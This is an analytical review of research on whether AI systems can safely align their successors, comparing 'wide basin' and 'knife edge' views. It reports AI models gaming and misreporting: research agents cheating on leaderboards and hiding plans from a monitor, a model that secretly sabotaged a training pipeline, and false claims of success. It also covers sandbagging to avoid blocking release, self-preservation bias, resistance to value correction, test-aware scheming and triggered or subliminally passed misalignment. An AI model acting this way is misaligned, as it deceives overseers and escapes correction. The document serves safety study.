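*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated alignment researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8. Four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour at a time. In each iteration, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained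 model and posted the score to a shared leaderboard. The search ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving.

The monitor barred the agents from using test questions and from writing the training answers themselves or taking them from a stronger model. About three quarters of the methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs. Claude's habits therefore had little chance to enter the training data, and Claude influenced the small model mostly through its choice of method.

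### What the agents achieved on ten failures

For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The table shows the best method for each failure, with figures from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The last column gives the size of a larger model on which Chen and colleagues later tried a leading method.

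| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
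| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The new title drops the word "reliably", and the revised abstract says the methods "largely" preserved other abilities. This correction is fair, because all ten trained models became worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost ability would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

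The gains carried over to tests outside the search. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method improved on the original model's score on all ten. The improvement also held on the larger models. In Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, the selected methods reduced that behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

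For gains to carry over to other tests, a team had to optimise several benchmarks at once. When a team worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Even with several benchmarks, the later part of the search may have added little. On deception, the audit score (where lower is safer) was 7.5 for the original model, 5.4 for a middling method and 5.7 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods on each of two failures, so it is unclear whether the gains level off.

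These results are strong evidence that an AI can reduce errors that people already know how to measure. They do less to distinguish the two views of succession, because each hidden benchmark tested the same cause of failure as the visible ones, using new material. Improvement should carry over that far under either view.

### Why the contest with 28 people was uneven

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods. These participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

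The people submitted a plan and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the one with the highest score. The highest of 150 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. Some human ideas scored zero because they failed the ability check, which a second attempt might have fixed.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes Claude's lead over the human researchers look larger than it was. According to the summary, Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several long searches, while the 20% is an average of six ideas that the researchers never got to test. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both used the same basic mechanism of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

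Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. In their better-controlled comparison, 30 searches that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. For failures with good benchmarks, the agents seem to need human help more with choosing what to measure than with suggesting methods.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

In the experiment most like succession, Claude Sonnet 5 was given the task of fixing an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had received some initial training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

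Sonnet 5 had to address ten failures together, because fixing one can worsen another. It could create training data but not new training methods. Chen and colleagues used Petri for scoring and rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or increased its evaluation awareness (its tendency to recognise that it is being tested).

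In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

The two percentages may overstate how similar the two models are. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the audit, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 results, whereas Anthropic's full training presumably served many purposes that the audit does not cover. Anthropic's claim in its summary that the solution is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure assumes that the two procedures do the same job. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other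 tasks.

In similar week-long searches on two open models, the results depended heavily on the rejection rules. On the smaller model, GLM-4-32B, the best acceptable attempt scored 21.6 out of 100 for improvement across ten kinds of harm. A rejected attempt scored 48.0, but much of that score came from refusing too many harmless requests. The experimenters had foreseen this shortcut and written a rule against it. Without that rule, the agents would have recorded the rejected attempt as their best result.

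In terms of the equation above, Sonnet 5 removed about 65% of the visible error in one round. That error originated in the early Opus 4.8 rather than in Sonnet 5, so the figure cannot be the repair rate. For succession, the relevant comparison is between the researcher's own error and the error left in the model it trained. Chen and colleagues compare the trained model with the released Opus 4.8 but not with Sonnet 5. Running the same audit on Sonnet 5 would take little work and would give a first estimate of whether the successor ended up better or worse than the system that aligned it.

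### Weak supervisors and strong students

An earlier Anthropic experiment from 2026 studied a different difficulty in succession, which is that the overseer may know less than the system it oversees. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model to label which of two chat answers was better, and trained a larger model on those labels. Some of the labels were wrong. The question was how close the larger model could get to the performance it would have reached with correct labels. Wen and colleagues measured this as the performance gap recovered:

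(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent a combined 800 hours and about $18,000, and recovered 0.97 of it.

The student can therefore avoid repeating many of its teacher's mistakes, as the wide-basin view predicts for errors in understanding. But the weak teacher did not choose its labels to serve a goal, and mistakes without a purpose are easier to average out than a consistent bias.

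The agents also had help that a real successor's developers would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that held the correct answers, and they sometimes exploited this by trying many random variations and keeping whichever happened to score best. On a mathematics task, the agents found that they could often ignore the weak teacher and pick the most common answer. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved performance by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the particular data and models.

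### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, a flawed researcher or teacher would do harm through its decisions or mistakes. Misalignment can also spread without either, through harmless-looking outputs, as it did from the misaligned models of Cloud and colleagues mentioned above. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic set-up. Experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes becomes fond of cats too.

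The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. A base model is the model that developers fine-tune to make different versions. The likely reason is that a trait corresponds to a small shift in the teacher's weights, which slightly alters everything the teacher writes. A student with almost the same weights can match those alterations most easily by making the same shift, but one with unrelated weights has to match them in some other way, which need not carry the trait.

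Later work suggests that subliminal learning occurs under fewer conditions than it first seemed. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect in Google's Gemma 3 but found that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights have less to worry about. However, the paper's explanation covers only open models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose workings OpenAI does not disclose.

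Subliminal learning matters to the dispute because better judgement in the teacher model does not prevent it. A teacher could sincerely try to produce clean data and still pass on its flaw, and a reader who checked every example would see nothing wrong. The danger is greatest when a laboratory repeatedly updates one base model with text from earlier versions. A successor trained from scratch would probably not inherit flaws this way. Chen and colleagues largely prevented subliminal learning by forbidding their agents to write training answers, so their results may not hold for laboratories that let agents write them.

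### Varying the alignment of the researcher

Chen and colleagues varied the failure, the model in training, the agents' tools and the starting ideas, but not how well aligned the researcher was. Their experiments therefore cannot show how a flawed researcher affects its successor. The following test would measure that effect.

Experimenters would start with nine copies of one capable model, prepared as in the self-revision test above. Eight would have a planted error, covering two kinds of error at four sizes each, and the ninth would be a control. Each copy would then give alignment training to an identical early version of another model.

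Each researcher should work on two kinds of successor. One starts without the planted error, to test whether the researcher passes the error on. The other starts with the error in 30% of its decisions, to test whether the researcher removes an error it shares.

If a benchmark measures the planted error, even a badly flawed researcher may remove the error just by optimising for the score. Half of the runs should therefore provide benchmarks only for other failures, so that the researcher's own judgement determines what happens to the planted error.

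The equation above gives the curves below for successors that start clean, with r = 0.5 and no new error. The middle column describes a researcher that passes on its error unchanged.

| Researcher's error | Successor's error if c = 0.4 (wide basin) | Successor's error if copied exactly | Successor's error if c = 0.02 (knife edge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
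| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | Off the scale |
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | Off the scale |

On a graph of the aligned AI's error against the researcher's, exact copying is a diagonal line. The wide-basin curve stays below the diagonal until the researcher's error reaches 0.4, while the knife-edge curve is above it for all but the smallest errors. The values depend on the round figures used, but the threshold is always where the curve crosses the diagonal.

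If the curve is flat, with little error in the successor whichever researcher trained it, the process may be tolerant, or the researchers may have done too little to affect the successor. Successors that start with the error can separate these explanations, because a researcher that did nothing would leave their error at 0.30.

Small errors would be the most informative. Experimenters would need roughly 600 independent decisions per model, plus repeated runs, to distinguish a successor error of 0.03 from one of 0.05. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. A design with nine researchers, two kinds of successor, two sets of benchmarks and three repeats would take 108 runs and cost about $100,000 before hardware. Getting permission to plant errors in a model capable enough to do the research would be harder than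 funding the runs.

The experimenters should measure each team's error as well as each agent's. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

The nearest existing work uses instructions to vary the automated researcher's intentions. In 2025, Johannes Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that automated researchers can subtly underperform on purpose. They studied whether overseers would catch deliberate sabotage, rather than how much error a mildly flawed researcher would leave in its successor.

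### Where a researcher's flaws would go unnoticed

People are more likely to notice a flawed AI researcher in some jobs than in others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular systems.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has chosen the goal. Chen and colleagues' main study is almost entirely empirical in this sense, because people chose the failures and the benchmarks. Flaws in the researcher are easiest to catch in this kind of work, since a bad method usually gets a bad score. The agents still cheated sometimes, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight it tried to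 disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some transcripts involved more than one of these. One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard by luck, but none became a reported result.

The 2.4% rate may be a poor guide to harder work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The 2.4% also includes only what a monitor from the same model family could find, often because the agent had written down its intention.

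Conceptual research includes deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt includes benchmark design in this category and notes that progress in conceptual research is hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks like these, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If an agent designs a faulty measure, every later study that optimises it inherits the fault.

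Their argument applies even if the agent is not hostile. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An agent can also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals a test's purpose to the model taking it.

Agreement between studies by copies of one agent is weak evidence for the same reason that agreement between similar tests is. For example, in Chen and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, 98% of the agents' methods used the same technique. In their jailbreak experiments, teams whose five members each started from a different human idea lost the extra variety within about 20 methods.

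Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, such as by auditing its training data or supervising its training. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was partly direct, although people still provided the audit. Without such an audit, a flaw could enter the successor through thousands of small decisions that nobody scores. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes a hypothetical case in which the instruction "check your work carefully" turns into "make your work look carefully checked" as models train their successors.

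Cotton-Barratt also thinks direct work offers the best case for a wide basin. A system that genuinely cared enough about being aligned, and was honest enough with itself, could review each change to its own values and tend to move further in the right direction. He warns that developers would struggle to be confident that the system had started in the right basin. He adds that they may become better at designing good training than at measuring its results. Choosing whichever successor scores best could then turn out worse than following the training process they believe in.

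Bowkis and colleagues describe how such errors could pass from one generation of AI agents to the next. Each generation helps estimate the probability that the next is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden aim. If the next generation will also do alignment research, the estimate must also cover whether anyone will be able to check that research well enough to judge the generation after it. A mistake at either step could let a misaligned successor through, even if the system that made the mistake had no value error.

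## Tests of whether measured alignment holds in new situations

A successor could pass every test described so far and still behave badly in an untested situation. The generalisation gap measures this danger as a model's failure rate in situations unlike its training and tests, minus its failure rate on familiar tests.

Suppose a model fails 30% of familiar tasks and 35% of unfamiliar ones, and safety training lowers these rates to 3% and 21%. The gap grows from 5 points to 18 even though the model improved on both, because failures fell by 90% on familiar tasks and only 40% on unfamiliar ones. Comparing these percentage falls is more informative than looking at the gap alone, since a model that fails half of both kinds of task has no gap. The wide-basin view predicts that the two falls will be similar, while the knife-edge view predicts a much smaller fall on unfamiliar tasks.

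Measured alignment can fail to hold in a new situation because safety training never covered it, or because the model recognises tests and behaves better during them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a test-like setting by comparing a model's conduct on the same task when the setting looks like a test and when it looks like ordinary use. In its worked example, a test finds scheming in 5% of cases, below the safety limit of 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. The paper also proves that an average over both settings cannot reveal the difference, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

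### Building a successor is an unfamiliar task

Developers have few records of an AI system doing the whole job of building a successor, so they cannot test this work the way they test chat answers. The work involves long periods of coding with tools, often with little supervision, and the result may decide which values the next system has. The error that matters in the earlier equation is the error during this work. With the figures above, it might be 0.21 when familiar tests show 0.03. If the threshold were 0.1, developers would conclude from the tests that the system was inside the basin when it was well outside.

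Anthropic has published an early example of how conduct can change in this kind of job. It found transcripts in which models secretly sabotaged AI research they objected to. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced values that a training pipeline needed with zeros, let the run appear to succeed, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models intervened without permission but said so. Developers may want a chat model to object to troubling requests, but here the objection led to deception.

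### Misalignment behind a trigger

Earlier experiments showed that a little good data quickly repairs emergent misalignment on the usual test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the repair holds when the questions resemble the bad data.

The researchers used the insecure-code dataset that had caused the original misalignment. They also gave the models good examples of ordinary helpful chat, either mixed in with the bad code or afterwards. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, in two forms: the plain question, and the same question with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The second form contained no harmful request, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to it.

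| Model | Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

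After the mixed training, GPT-4o appeared almost perfectly aligned on plain questions, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. But about a quarter of its answers were misaligned when the questions used the code format. The model had apparently learned to behave well in chat but badly near code. Some misalignment appeared under the code format even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

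In the last row, misalignment survives 10,000 good examples, but the effect is much weaker than this usual summary suggests. The 0.41% rate is only about ten answers out of 2,400 across three training runs. Dubiński and colleagues describe this as ten times the rate on plain questions, which would mean roughly ten answers against one. If GPT-4o started near the 25% seen with mostly insecure code, the good examples removed about 98% of the triggered misalignment. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, where some triggered misalignment remained after about 43,000 good examples.

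Other triggers also produced misaligned answers. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which a fifth were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The training data included no harmless fish recipes, so it gave no examples of good behavior around fish. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions that resembled a request for class materials, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A control model trained on secure code stayed near zero.

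The mixed-data result is the worrying one for someone who holds the knife-edge view. Real training data is always a mixture, and a flawed predecessor's contributions might well share a recognisable format. The trigger in these experiments was also code, which an AI researcher sees all day. Supporters of the wide-basin view can point to the last row, where good training at the end removed nearly all of the error in both forms. They can add that no model in the study tried to find or fix its own flaw.

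An experiment could settle this by having a model try to correct its own misalignment. Researchers would plant misalignment behind a trigger, give the model its training records, and ask it to find where it might misbehave and write examples to correct that behaviour. A separate team would keep the trigger secret and test afterwards whether it still caused failures. If triggered failures fell about as much as ordinary ones, even when nobody had named the trigger, that would favour the wide-basin view. If only ordinary failures fell, that would favour the knife-edge view.

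### Reward hacking in production training

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but a model can learn bad behavior in normal training. In reward hacking, for example, a model earns a high score without doing the task, such as by tricking the program that checks its code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to do this in the company's production reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the hacking led to broader misalignment, as training on insecure code had.

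MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where a model works through a task with tools. This gap matters more for succession than the ten stray answers from GPT-4o, because the misalignment came from a realistic training process and building a successor is agentic work.

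Anthropic recommended inoculation prompting as the remedy. During training, developers add a statement to the prompt that the bad behaviour is allowed, for example that reward hacking is acceptable on these coding tasks. The model still learns to hack, but because it had permission, it is less likely to cheat in general. This lowered misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique when training Claude. Adding the permission to finished transcripts and training on those did not prevent the misalignment, particularly on agentic tests.

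#### Inoculation can leave a trigger

Anthropic tested its inoculated models without the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also tested models with such prompts put back, and with prompts that only resembled them. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocent-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same answer format as those 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when that sentence was in the test prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models.

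These models learned from fixed examples, while Anthropic's learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Both differences seem to help. Under its exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with full reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. With the reasoning deleted, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so the reasoning text explains only part of the drop.

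An AI system that helps train its successor is unusually likely to read inoculation prompts, because they will be in the training files. It is unknown whether reading one in a file would act as a trigger, but testing this would take few resources.

On the knife-edge view, MacDiarmid's result shows that safety training fixes only the behavior it covers, and that the remaining misalignment appears when the system has tools. On the wide-basin view, it is unsurprising that agentic conduct lagged, because the safety training covered only chat, and a simple change to the prompts removed most of the problem at its source. A test could distinguish the two views by including some types of agentic work in the safety training and holding others back, especially training another model. The wide-basin view predicts that misalignment will fall by a similar share on the included and held-back types. If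 each new type of work needs its own safety training, that training will always lag behind the work systems are given, as Gillen expects.

### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tried to train models out of scheming, a more deliberate failure in which a model pursues a hidden aim. Scheming is hard to observe directly, so they measured covert actions. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes these as acts such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The tests covered dozens of scenarios, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all took covert actions.

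The training method was deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to read and reason about written rules, in this case rules against scheming, before it acts. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that covert actions fell by a factor of up to 30.

Some of that fall occurred because the models recognised the tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers deleted passages in which a model reasoned that it was being tested, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning into other transcripts. Neither change accounted for all of the behaviour. Hobbhahn suggested that the models may have several goals, or that deleting the visible reasoning leaves some of the recognition in place.

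The researchers had also removed training examples that mentioned evaluation, but evaluation awareness rose anyway. Hobbhahn concluded that developers should expect it by default when they train modern models with reinforcement learning.

#### Awareness also grows without safety training

The main follow-up is OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published in March 2026. They studied a stage of o3's training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The model's stated awareness of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment.

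Schoen and Nitishinskaya prefer a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work when the task mentions neither. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is being tested, and its guess about the grader can be wrong. The table compares the model at the end of ability training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
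|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not stated |
| Underperforming on a quiz where a high score would block release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the strong result on the log test meant that the model had become honest or that it had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. The quiz result is a clear failure, with underperformance rising more than sixfold by release. The final model appeared partly motivated by what a high score would mean for its own deployment. Incentives also mattered during the ability training, when awareness increased only if high scores would block release, not if low scores would.

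Metagaming was rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Good behaviour that depends on metagaming would therefore often be absent in real use.

Safety training may also need repeating after each round of ability training. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* mentions that models which had already received safety training reasoned more about reward after further ability training, but it does not examine this in depth. Each generation in a chain of successors would receive more ability training, which could keep introducing new errors.

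#### Whether awareness hides much misconduct

Models probably recognise tests more often than they state. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the difference is large, citing Anthropic research on a model's internal activity. That research found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of tests of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. The size of the difference is uncertain because the figure they cite for stated awareness, about 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7, comes from a separate alignment evaluation. Unstated recognition would also make a fall in stated awareness hard to interpret. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples in July 2026, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or just mention them less often.

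Models do not always behave better when they think they are being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguished two kinds of test awareness in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought a prompt was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought someone was testing its limits. Researchers who suppress test awareness without separating the two kinds could therefore shift behaviour in either direction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more sycophantic made them better at noticing signs of a test, so some test-aware behaviour may come from a wish to please the researcher.

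On the knife-edge reading of the anti-scheming result, training reduced scheming mainly where the model expected to be observed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence for the wide-basin reply. It measured how often models are biased towards keeping themselves in operation. Steering one model's internal activity to make it more aware of being tested lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. But suppressing awareness did not raise the rate in either of the two models tested, as it should have if they had been hiding the bias. This fits the incomplete effects that Hobbhahn described, and suggests that awareness distorts some results without explaining them all. However, both models rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there was little awareness to suppress.

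Vishwarupe and colleagues identify the measurement missing from the anti-scheming study. Deleting a model's thoughts about testing does not reproduce the conditions of ordinary use. Researchers would have to run the same tasks before and after the training in settings matched to ordinary use, and check that people cannot tell these settings from real ones. If most of the 30-fold fall in covert actions remains in these settings, the training changed the model's behavior in general. If covert actions return to nearly their level before training, the model mostly learned to avoid them when it is being tested.

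The model has to believe the scenario is real, which may be difficult to achieve. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose answers contain a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. Hobbhahn encountered a problem specific to succession when OpenAI's o4-mini, in a test about a successor system, refused to believe that a model called o4 or o5 could exist. Apollo had to change the whole scenario.

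### What pretraining text teaches a model about AI

The studies above all start from a pretrained model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether the portrayal of AI in pretraining text affects how a model later behaves. This text could become a way for one generation of models to influence the next, as AI systems write more of it and people write more about what those systems do.

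Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received ordinary web text, and another received text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more received ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. All the models then answered 4,174 questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

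The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

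Documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices by 80% on the questions they covered and by 85% on those they didn't, so the improvement carried over in full. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and the sets cover similar dangers. The improvement therefore carried over to new questions of a familiar type, which both views predict.

The other scores, 45% and 51%, are close to the 50% that a model would get by picking at random, so they are weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model prone to misbehave. But they show that the bad documents had much less effect than the good ones. The difference was smaller when Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining, where the bad documents had a larger effect.

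#### How much survives post-training

All the models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap between them fell from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 after it, so roughly 70% of it remained.

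Developers could get most of this benefit without restarting pretraining. When the good documents made up half of a final stage containing about 1% of the training text, the post-trained model made 15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2% when good documents were used throughout. Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad documents made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to remove in post-training when the earlier training documents show it clearly. If so, some early errors might make later repair easier, although bad documents in the later stages of pretraining did lasting harm.

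These results give the wide-basin view a plausible mechanism. If one generation behaves well, what people and AI systems write about it could make the next generation better, and ordinary post-training would not erase the gain. A series of well-publicised failures could make the next generation worse in the same way. Good pretraining also does not seem to protect a model from later bad data, since Tice and colleagues found that it did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their models were too small to work as agents, so all the results come from choices between two written options.

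Researchers could test whether the loop corrects itself by training several chains of models, with each model writing the documents about AI for the next. The chains would start with different shares of good and bad documents. Researchers would have to score the models on agentic work, such as preparing a successor's training data, as well as on written questions. If the chains approached the same low failure rate on the agentic work, that would support the wide-basin view. If their failure rates stayed apart, or converged only on the written questions, the models would have learned from the good documents which answers to give but not how to behave when they build something.

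## Observations across model sizes, generations and deployed systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose the flaw or the training to study. Released models have whatever flaws arose in training, but they come in many sizes and several generations, and some already work with little supervision. Comparing them could show whether value errors shrink as systems improve.

If a developer trains a small model and a large one on the same data in the same way, size explains any difference in their errors. Between generations, the developer also changes the data, the safety training and often the written rules. A falling error rate across generations may therefore reflect only better alignment training, and it could hide a tendency for size alone to make errors worse.

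### Do more capable models have more coherent values?

Omohundro's argument for a knife edge depends on the agent having a consistent ranking of outcomes, because only such an agent has something definite to protect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such rankings in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They fitted a utility function to each model's answers and checked how well it predicted the model's choices.

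The fit improved with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. The most capable models gave their own top-ranked option in answer to more than 60% of open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

Some of these coherent values were bad. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Other values were reassuring, because models generally became strongly opposed to gaining power by force as they grew more capable.

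The test most relevant to succession described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues call a fall in corrigibility. They add that this does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. A model that strongly prefers honesty should also dislike losing that preference, so the result is worrying only where the preference is wrong. But a model that opposes changes to all its strong preferences will also oppose correction of the wrong ones, as the knife-edge view predicts.

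The trend links coherence to capability, but it can't isolate the effect of size because the 23 models came from different developers who used different training methods.

#### The 2026 critiques

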